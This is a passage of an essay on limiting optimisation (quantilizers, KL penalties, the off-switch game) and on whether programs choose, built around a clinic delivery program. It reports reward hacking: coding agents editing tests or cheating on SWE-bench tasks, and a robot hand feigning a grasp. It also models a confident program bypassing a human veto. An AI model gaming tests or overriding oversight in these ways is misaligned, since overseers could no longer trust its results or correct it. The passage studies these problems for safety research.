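So the expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of ordinary behaviour, whatever the harm is and however badly the proxy ranks it.

Suppose dispatchers at the clinic choose each of 10,000 plans equally often. One plan does a million units of harm and the rest do none, so ordinary behaviour has an expected harm of 100. The harmful plan also has the highest proxy score, so a maximiser picks it every time. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 picks it once in 100 choices, for an expected harm of 10,000. This is exactly 100 times the ordinary figure, so the bound can't be any tighter.

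The choice of *q* trades off the proxy score against this risk. If proxy scores under ordinary behaviour are normally distributed, the averages are as follows.

| Fraction *q* | Average proxy score, in standard deviations above the ordinary average | Largest possible increase in expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | None |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 10 times |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 100 times |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1,000 times |

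Going from the top tenth of plans to the top thousandth almost doubles the score, but it multiplies the worst-case harm by 100. This is a better argument for moderation than satisficing offers, since a satisficer may accept a harmful plan simply because it is the first to reach the required score.

The guarantee depends on how safe the ordinary behaviour is. If one ordinary plan in 1,000 leads to a fatal crash, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could choose such a plan up to one time in ten. Demski and Garrabrant find the method appealing because it doesn't require trusting each individual action, but they ask where trusted distributions would come from. Records of human dispatchers provide little evidence about a machine that can do things no dispatcher could.

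The bound can become useless when the program makes a series of choices. If it quantilizes separately at each of 20 steps with *q* = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 10²⁰ times as likely as under ordinary behaviour. Quantilizing once over plans for the whole day keeps the factor at 10, but the designers then have to know how common whole plans are.

The method also rules out most of what people might want from a very capable system. A brilliant plan that ordinary behaviour would produce once in a billion days becomes at most 100 times as likely when *q* is 0.01, so the program will almost never find it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) objects to weaker optimisation in general because it restricts an agent's planning everywhere, including where planning would be useful, and says the safety gained is unlikely to make up for this.

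It also discusses limiting how far ahead an agent is trained to seek reward. In experiments it cites, combining this limit with an overseer's approval of each step avoided reward hacks that take several steps. For example, a coding agent trained this way gains nothing by writing easy tests so it can pass them later. The method relies on the overseer to recognise which steps will be useful later.

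### Penalties for straying from a base policy

In practice, developers usually rely on a Kullback–Leibler penalty. As Wang and colleagues set it out, training looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\text{expected proxy reward} \;-\; \beta \times D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where π_ref is the reference policy, often the model as it was before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. It is a different β from the one in the gold-score curve.

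The policy that maximises this multiplies each answer's original probability by *e* to the power of the answer's reward divided by β, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If β is 1 and one answer scores 10 points more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 22,000. This factor has no upper limit, so a large enough error in the proxy can outweigh the penalty. By contrast, a quantilizer multiplies an answer's probability by at most 1/*q*, however high the score.

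Suppose that under the base policy an agent deletes the clinic's records once in a million days, and that training raises this to one day in ten while leaving the relative frequency of everything else alone. The divergence is

$$0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.000001} + 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.999999} \approx 1.06.$$

For comparison, picking the best of ten answers produces a divergence of about 1.4. The deletion has become 100,000 times as likely within a budget that would look modest in ordinary training. A quantilizer with a divergence of at most 1.06 could have made it no more than 2.9 times as likely. The penalty measures only how much the probabilities have changed, and Gao and colleagues point out that a very small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially.

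The penalty can fall short even without the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues studied. In the reward-model experiments, the penalized language model reached a higher proxy score at a given distance from its starting point, but not a higher gold score. The penalty therefore had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

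Stopping early is still useful when developers know where to stop, which requires some measure of quality besides the proxy. They can also replace the proxy during training with one trained on new comparisons of the model's latest answers. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the curve *R(d)* = *d*(α − β log *d*) to the gold score. If the distance *d* is divided equally among *k* rounds, each with a new reward model, and the same curve holds in every round, the gold score improves by β*d* log *k*. On these assumptions, ten rounds would put the peak at ten times the distance and make it ten times as high. The assumptions must fail at some number of rounds, and new comparisons won't correct mistakes that the people making them share.

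A penalty for departing from the base policy can't improve that policy either. If a model has already learned to edit tests, keeping it close to its present behaviour preserves the test editing.

### The off-switch game

The methods described so far restrain a system that treats its proxy as the whole objective. Russell instead proposed making the machine uncertain about the true objective. The *off-switch game* is a simple model of why such a machine might let people stop it.

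Suppose the clinic's program is evaluating whether to cancel a delivery round to make time for repairs. It estimates a 0.6 probability that cancelling is worth +10 to the clinic and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −12. The program can cancel the round at once, do nothing, or propose the plan to the manager, who knows which value is correct and can veto the plan. A veto is worth 0.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2.
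- Doing nothing is worth 0.
- Proposing the plan is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Disabling the veto would lower the expected value from 6 to 1.2, so the program asks and leaves the veto in place. The difference of 4.8 is the expected loss that the veto prevents. More generally, if *U* is the unknown value of the act, a veto by a well-informed person replaces *U* with the larger of *U* and 0. The average of that larger value is at least 0 and at least the average of *U*. So an agent of this kind never lowers its expected value by asking such a person, provided asking has no drawbacks of its own.

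Real managers make mistakes. Suppose the manager gives the right verdict with probability *r*, whether the plan is good or bad. Asking is then worth

$$0.6 \times 10\,r \;-\; 0.4 \times 12\,(1-r) \;=\; 10.8\,r - 4.8,$$

which exceeds 1.2 only if *r* is above about 0.56. This is a low standard, but it rises as the program grows more confident that the plan is good.

| Program's probability that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking a well-informed manager | Accuracy the manager needs |
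|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 6 | 56% |
| 0.9 | 7.8 | 9 | 88% |
| 0.99 | 9.78 | 9.9 | 98.8% |

A program that is 99% sure of its choice would bypass a manager who is right 95% of the time. If its confidence is justified, bypassing the manager has the higher expected value. But a program that learns quickly will often become confident, and it then has less incentive to accept correction. At 99% confidence, even a perfect manager adds only 0.12 to the expected value, so a small penalty for waiting is enough to make the program act alone.

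A person's errors may also depend on what the machine does. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand trained on human feedback that learned only to look as though it was grasping a ball. Its supervisors could object at any time, but they approved of what they saw. A veto protects against plans that look bad to the person who holds it, and a system rewarded for approval may learn to make its plans look good.

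The other objection is that the machine's probabilities may be wrong. Suppose the correct probability is 0.6, but the program starts from a mistaken prior and believes it is 0.99, and asking reduces the payoff by 0.5. The program calculates an expected value of 9.78 for acting and 9.4 for asking, so it acts. The true expected values are 1.2 for acting and 5.5 for asking. The program's uncertainty about the objective was too small to protect the clinic.

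A prior that leaves out the true objective is worse. Suppose every objective the program considers puts some value on speed and none on patients' privacy, and it plans to save time by sending medical records to an outside firm. When the manager vetoes the plan, none of the program's hypotheses explains the veto, so it concludes that she made a mistake. More vetoes may only convince it that she is unreliable. With enough weight on a catch-all hypothesis, the program would treat every veto as evidence about the objective, but it would then ask her for approval more often than necessary.

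Some of today's coding agents cheat less when they can hand a problem back to a person, even though they don't calculate the value of a veto. Zhong and colleagues told agents that if they found an error in a task, they could flag it for a person and stop. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, which have no honest solution, this cut cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, another OpenAI model. The effect was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on the original tasks fell only slightly.

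## Whether computing the best option counts as choosing

When urgent deliveries are counted three times, the clinic's program selects plan C, and the manager may well say that the program chose it. She could mean only that plan C had the highest score, or she could mean that the program did what a dispatcher does when thinking over the day's parcels and settling on a route. People have long disputed whether any program can do that, and much of the dispute is about whether anything is left to choose when a process can have only one result.

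### Calculation without choice

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that played a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's words into questions. People became so attached to it that he began to worry about what else they would hand over to computers. In a 1976 book he distinguished deciding from choosing. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short summary of the book, describes deciding as a computational activity that people can program, and choosing as a product of judgement, which can include non-mathematical factors such as emotions.

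*Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes Weizenbaum, who refuses to call a computer's decision a judgement because it comes from "a logical process which could have only one outcome". The clinic's program fits that description, because once it has the plans, the probabilities and the weight of three, it can only choose plan C.

Hill argues in *Articulation of Decision Responsibility* that programs do not decide, because they only carry out decisions that people made elsewhere. Where a reporter might write that a program decided one offender is more likely to reoffend than another, Hill would have them write that the first offender scored higher on factors that a company's staff selected and weighted in advance. A program that sells a share once it has lost a set percentage applies a decision that somebody made earlier, without knowing what today's market would be like.

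Hill doesn't think surprising results change this. What the programmers' conditions jointly imply was already in the code, even if the programmers failed to foresee it. In deep learning, nobody can read the conditions off the finished network, but the designers selected the examples it learned from or planned to look for patterns in the data.

This works well for the clinic, where the manager set the weight of three and the program worked out what followed. It works less well for the coding agents that edited tests after developers told them not to. The developers' earlier decisions explain how such an agent came about, but nobody decided that it should edit the tests. If the agent didn't decide it either, then no one did, which is an odd thing to say about steps that led to exactly the result the agent was scored on.

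Weizenbaum's reason for denying judgement to computers would also apply to people if brains follow physical laws as strictly as programs follow code. The philosopher Christian List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes Daniel Dennett's description of a person as roughly a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism. Anyone who wants to deny judgement to computers but not to people has to say what people have that programs lack.

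One answer draws on John Searle's idea that there is a gap between having reasons and acting on them. Suppose a dispatcher has concluded that plan C is best. She still has to send the van, and she might put it off or stubbornly follow plan A instead. The program has no such gap, because once it has scored the plans, the max function returns plan C.

Random numbers don't create the right kind of gap. Suppose the program picks one of the lower-scoring plans at random on one day in ten. Its scores no longer settle what it does, but when the van leaves on plan A, nothing about the patients or the parcels explains why. The program now has less control over the van. Hill points out that ordinary computers calculate their "random" numbers from code anyway, but a truly random source would have the same drawback. *Choice Paralysis* (MacBride, 2023) quotes List's worry that an act which the agent's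 beliefs and desires left undetermined would be a "fluke event".

So chance can't be what fills the gap in people. A defender of the gap will say that the person fills it by acting for reasons that don't force the act. That matches how deciding feels, but it doesn't yet explain how an act can depend on the person without either following from the person's state or being partly a matter of luck.

### Machines that react and machines that compare

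Gary Drescher distinguishes machines that merely react from machines that compare the results of possible acts. The clinic could run its van with a program that follows the rule "take the back road if the main road is jammed", or with one that predicts how many deliveries the van would make on each road and picks the road with more.

On most days, the rule-following program and the planning program send the van the same way. When the council closes a bridge on the back road, the rule-following program keeps sending the van there until someone rewrites the rule. The planning program changes the route as soon as someone enters the closure, because it now predicts that a van sent that way would make no deliveries.

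Both programs only do what their code implies, but the planning program gets its result by working out what would happen on roads the van doesn't take. If it had predicted more deliveries by the back road, the van would have gone that way. The rejected option therefore contributes to the result, even if an engineer with the code and the traffic data could have said in advance which road the program would select.

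Someone who sides with Weizenbaum can accept all this and still decline to call it a choice, since he never claimed that computers are bad at comparing options. But the example does undermine the inference that if a process could have only one outcome, the alternatives played no part in it.

### List's three conditions

List thinks some machines could have free will in a practical sense. He sets three conditions for it, which he considers jointly necessary and sufficient, perhaps with some fine-tuning.

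- *Intentional agency*: the system acts towards goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities*: it sometimes has different courses of action open to it.
- *Causal control*: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

The conditions match distinctions that courts already draw. A person who plans a crime normally meets all three, and a sleepwalker who hurts someone does not.

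A mental state causally controls an action only if the person would not have acted without it and would have acted the same way with it in similar circumstances. For example, a committee member raises her arm because she intends to vote yes. A neuroscientist could in principle describe the exact state of her brain at that moment, but that description is too specific to be a good explanation, because her arm would still have gone up if a few neurons had fired differently and she had still intended to vote yes.

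List tests whether a system meets the conditions by asking whether we can best explain its behaviour by assuming that it does. Dennett used this kind of test to define an agent. List allows a more cautious reading, in which a good explanation is evidence of agency, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself.

### How a deterministic program can have alternatives

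List argues that a program can meet the condition on alternatives even if its present state determines its next step. The argument depends on describing the same machine at two levels.

1. At the lowest level, the machine's state includes every bit in its memory. Given that state, only one thing can happen next.
2. At the level of agency, its state includes only what it believes and wants. Many arrangements of bits can realise the same beliefs and goals.
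3. Some of these arrangements may lead to one act and some to another. Given only the beliefs and goals, both acts are possible.
4. People explain choices at the level of agency, so the possibilities at that level are the ones that matter for free will.

Suppose two routes tie, and the program takes the main road if its clock shows an even number of milliseconds and the back road if the number is odd. Only one route is possible given a full description of the machine, which includes the clock, but both are possible given only the program's beliefs about the roads and its goals for the patients.

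A sceptic will say that the second description just leaves something out. "A coin under a cup" leaves both heads and tails open, but nobody thinks the coin has a choice. List would agree, because no good explanation of the coin mentions beliefs or goals. That reply is fair, but it means that a change of level can create alternatives of the relevant kind only if the system already qualifies as an agent.

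A strict maximiser seems to have alternatives only when it doesn't control which one it takes. In the tie, the program's beliefs and goals leave both routes open, but the clock settles which one it takes. When plan C scores highest, the program's beliefs and goals do control the result, but a description that includes the exact scores leaves no other plan open.

List's discussion of Martin Luther suggests that computing the best option can still count as choosing. When the authorities asked Luther to confirm or renounce his criticism of the Church, he allegedly answered that he could do no other. List thinks Luther could have renounced it, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do. In the same sense, the clinic's program could take plan B, though not while it ranks plan C higher. List also thinks predictable choices are still choices, as when he orders a drink without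 alcohol and his friends knew he would.

This is an ordinary and useful sense of "could". It is weaker than what many people want from free will, because it requires only that plan B was among the options and would have won under a different ranking. It doesn't require that the same program, with nothing about it changed, might have taken plan B that morning. Compatibilist philosophers think human free will doesn't require this either, and List cites a survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers identified as compatibilists.

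### Three programs under List's test

List discusses chess computers and language models, and his test extends easily to a sorting routine.

| System | Does explaining it as an agent add anything? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting routine | No. The key and the list explain every output | No free will |
| Chess program | List says no, but this is doubtful for a strong program | None according to List |
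| Language-model agent | Often, though not for everything it does | Partial at most |

A routine that sorts students by age puts Dave before Jane because 10 is less than 12. Saying that it wanted the youngest student first would not help anyone predict how it will sort other students. List says much the same about a thermostat. We can describe it as "believing" that a room is too cold, but we understand it perfectly well as a switch.

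List treats a chess program similarly, concluding that calling it a free agent would over-interpret it. The program evaluates the legal moves and plays the one its objective function rates highest, which looks like choosing. His reason is that we could also describe the program without any goals or options, as a system whose states are board positions, with a fixed rule that leads from each position to the next.

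List's own footnote weakens the conclusion. If the fixed rule can't be stated without mentioning the objective function, then the description still involves choosing. Nobody could write out the rule for a strong chess program position by position, because there are far too many positions. An opponent predicts its moves by asking which of them would win. List says the case for free will returns when a system is so complex that explanations without goals become infeasible in practice, and a program like Deep Blue seems to meet that standard better than his example suggests. It is still an agent with only one goal and no information about anything beyond the board.

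Another doubt is whether language models have beliefs and goals at all. Critics describe them as "stochastic parrots" that produce statistically likely text, and the models can give inconsistent answers to different users. List cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who reply that accurate beliefs might be useful for predicting text, so training could produce them as a by-product. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that language models had learned representations of space and time that were robust to changes in the prompt.

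Wang thinks a language model that recommends a holiday is only playing the part of a decision-maker, and says that no known AI has intentionality, the property of having states that are about something. A self-driving car may always slow down to avoid a 50% chance of killing a pedestrian, as a good driver would, but on Wang's view only the driver responds to a reason. List would look for whatever best explains the car's behaviour, so the two disagree about whether a state that functions as a belief is a belief.

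The holiday example fits an adviser better than it fits an agent that can edit files and run code. Such an agent changes the world it describes, and researchers can test what makes the difference to its actions. When Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader, its behaviour changed too, which is close to the evidence needed to show causal control, one of List's conditions. But models didn't write better when Zhou and Ackerman offered them a prize they ranked highly. And when a model picks whichever option comes first, the order of the options controls the result, rather than the model's preferences. So a language-model agent may have causal control over some of its actions but not others. List can accept this, since MacBride quotes him as saying that free will need not be all or nothing.

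Most of these agents also act only when a person prompts them. Sven Nyholm argues that we should therefore see their agency as part of a collaboration in which humans start and supervise the work. List compares such a system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is real but sometimes dormant. He imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for long periods and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance. The example shows that needing an initial instruction doesn't rule out agency, since a human coastguard also acts on orders.

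### Responsibility and consciousness

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Sharif University of Technology, argues that List confuses free will with *functional autonomy*, the ability to pursue a goal flexibly without a person intervening in real time, and proposes three levels instead.

| Level | What it requires | Current AI systems |
|---|---|---|
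| Functional autonomy | Pursuing fixed goals without live human intervention | Self-driving cars and language models on routine tasks |
| Strong free will | Revising ultimate goals in the light of values | None |
| Moral responsibility | Sensitivity to norms and reflective access to reasons | None |

The article's main concern is that if any sufficiently complex system counts as free, developers can say that the system made the decision and they didn't. List's theory does not support that excuse, because he holds that responsibility requires moral agency, including a capacity for moral thought, as well as free will. A developer could still exploit the term "free will", because a jury or the public would take it to mean more than List does.

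The article also draws on the philosopher Robert Kane, who holds that a free agent must be the ultimate source of its own ends. A developer gave the clinic's program its goal, so the program isn't the source of that goal, however well it pursues it. List replies to demands of this kind that they would rule out free will for people too, since nobody controls everything that shaped their character. That reply defeats the strictest form of the requirement. But adults can examine the aims they grew up with and drop some of them, which the clinic's program can't do. The middle row of the table marks this difference without requiring anyone to be the ultimate source of their own ends.

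According to the article, revising goals in this way requires consciousness, because a being has to feel that something matters before it can care about values. The article cites experiments in which people ascribed free will to robots only if they assumed the robots were conscious. Those experiments show how people use the term "free will", but they don't establish that a system without feelings couldn't weigh its goals against one another and change them.

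MacBride gives a more theoretical argument that choice needs consciousness. On this view, only conscious experience determines what a mental state is about. Suppose the clinic's program has an internal state that switches on when the main road is clear. The state might represent a clear road or a particular reading from a traffic sensor. If the program isn't conscious, nothing determines which of these the state represents, so nothing determines what the program believes or which act its beliefs support. MacBride calls this *choice paralysis*.

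A program in this condition would still work, and the van would still leave on time, but it would be wrong to say that the program had chosen the route. This argument depends on the claim that only experience can fix content, which is far from obvious. For example, how a system behaves when its sensor breaks is some evidence of whether it is tracking the road or the sensor's reading. List defines free will by what an outside observer can explain and treats consciousness as a separate matter. He thinks a being could in principle act freely without experiencing anything.

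### When the ranking gives no answer

On the views so far, choosing, if machines can do it, has something to do with finding the best option. Ruth Chang thinks a distinctive part of human agency begins when neither option ranks above the other. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* describes a talk Chang gave in February 2025 about options that are on a par, which differ in value without either being better. On her view, people faced with such options either commit or drift.

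Committing to an option means putting oneself behind some feature of it, which makes the option more valuable. In Chang's example, someone could build a good life with Harry, Tom or Dick. By committing to Harry, that person makes Harry the best partner for them. Someone who drifts may also end up with Harry, and may even have picked him intentionally, but without the commitment Harry remains on a par with Tom and Dick.

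This view is attractive because it gives the chooser something to contribute. Anyone who adds up the scores correctly will find plan C if it is already best, so it hardly matters who does the adding. But when nothing makes one option best, more arithmetic won't help, and what happens next depends on the chooser. People's commitments also determine which values they have afterwards.

List's earlier work suggests almost the opposite. MacBride reports that List and Wlodek Rabinowicz describe cases in which an agent does not choose freely, including when it cannot resolve a conflict between its reasons and when reason can't settle which option to take. So List and Rabinowicz may see agency breaking down in the kind of situation where Chang sees people exercising it most fully. Chang could agree with them about a person who resolves the conflict by committing, but they would disagree about whether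 the person had discovered a sufficient reason or created one.

Chang holds that machines can never replicate commitment. A machine might predict what a person would commit to, but unless the person actually commits, its values and the person's will differ. This is convincing when the machine is meant to substitute for the person, because a program that correctly predicts that someone would commit to Harry has not committed that person to him. Wang makes a more limited claim about a different question, whether a machine could make commitments of its own.

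Wang defines resolving a hard choice as forming a preference where the agent had none, through deliberation that changes the agent. If Sartre's student had decided to fight after thinking it over, he would have made himself into someone who put the war first. If he had tossed a coin, he would have gone to war still divided. Wang's *Resolution Problem* is that no known technology lets an AI agent resolve a hard choice in this way, even if it can recognise that the choice is hard.

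The example of the clinic's van shows why producing a preference isn't enough. When the manager allowed any weight from 1.3 to 1.5 for an urgent delivery, the three scoring functions disagreed about plans A and C. A program could end the disagreement by raising the bottom of the range to 1.45. At that weight, plan A would score 42.25 and plan C 43.5, and plan C would also score higher at every weight above it. The program would have changed its objective and acquired a preference for plan C. But if it raised the bottom of the range because of a designer's tie-breaking rule or a random number, it would have resolved nothing in Wang's sense.

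Some existing systems modify their own reward models, for example in *meta-reinforcement learning*, where a system learns how to learn. Wang replies that people still design the higher-level procedure that governs these changes, and do so for their own purposes. Evolution and upbringing also shaped how people revise their goals, but Wang sees a difference, because a person's self-revision doesn't normally serve a higher authority's purposes.

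This makes the problem less about mechanism, because the same code could count as revising its own goals or as following a designer's plan, depending on whose purposes governed the revision. Human cases vary in this way too. A recruit whom an army has trained to value obedience has also changed in a way that serves someone else. The difference between humans and today's machines is still large, but it looks like one of degree. Wang relies on experts for the claim that suitable technology doesn't currently exist, and doesn't claim to prove that this will remain true.

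It is less clear whether anyone should build such a system. Wang says a machine can handle a hard choice by referring it to a person, picking at random, or resolving it. A machine that resolved hard choices by changing its objectives might drift away from what people want, and its decisions would be harder to interpret. People may also want to keep some choices between values for themselves, however capable the machine is. Limiting the changes would reduce the danger, though Wang warns that it may be hard to distinguish limited autonomy from full autonomy.

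Wang's argument for resolution is that picking at random breaks the causal link between an agent's internal states and its actions, which partly releases the agent from accountability. If society ever holds AI agents accountable for hard choices, the agents will have to resolve those choices rather than pick at random. Wang calls this a big "if", because most philosophers doubt that AI agents can be accountable.

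### The quality of the option and who answers for it

If a dispatcher, the clinic's program or a printed timetable sends the van out on plan C, the same 30 urgent parcels arrive, and the patients who needed them are equally well off in each case. How good the plan was doesn't depend on whether a deterministic program has alternatives or whether choosing requires consciousness.

Some of the abilities in dispute affect which plans a system selects. A program that compares results will cope with a closed bridge better than one that only reacts. Weizenbaum thought computers lacked compassion and wisdom, and a dispatcher who knows what it is like to wait for medicine may weigh a delay more accurately than a program does. If so, her plans will be better because of her ranking, which the clinic could try to copy. Searle's gap, if it matters here, means that people can see the best plan and not carry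 it out.

Chang's view is the exception, because if commitment adds value, choosing an option can itself make it better. A clinic's staff may make plan C the best plan for them by committing themselves to urgent care, but a program that selected the plan on their behalf could not. This matters most for marriages, careers and the purposes of institutions, and less for parcels, where most of the value lies in what reaches the patient.

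The disagreements have more effect on who is responsible for the result. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) quotes a 1972 passage in which Weizenbaum warned that no human would be responsible anymore for "what the machine says", which would leave people no basis for challenging it. He later granted that computers might sometimes reach correct decisions in courts and psychiatry, but he still held that they ought not to be given such tasks, because they would reach those decisions on grounds that no human should accept. His objection would therefore still apply even if the computer's verdicts were proven to be as accurate as a judge's.

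Hill wants to keep people answerable by changing how we talk. Hill's best replacement for "the algorithm decided" is "the result of the programmed assumptions is", though Hill asks readers for other ideas. List's way of talking need not hide the people involved. He points out that a good explanation of a choice usually gives the reason an agent did one thing and not another. If a patient whose medicine came late asks why the van took plan B and not plan C, the answer is that somebody at the clinic had set the program to count every parcel the same.
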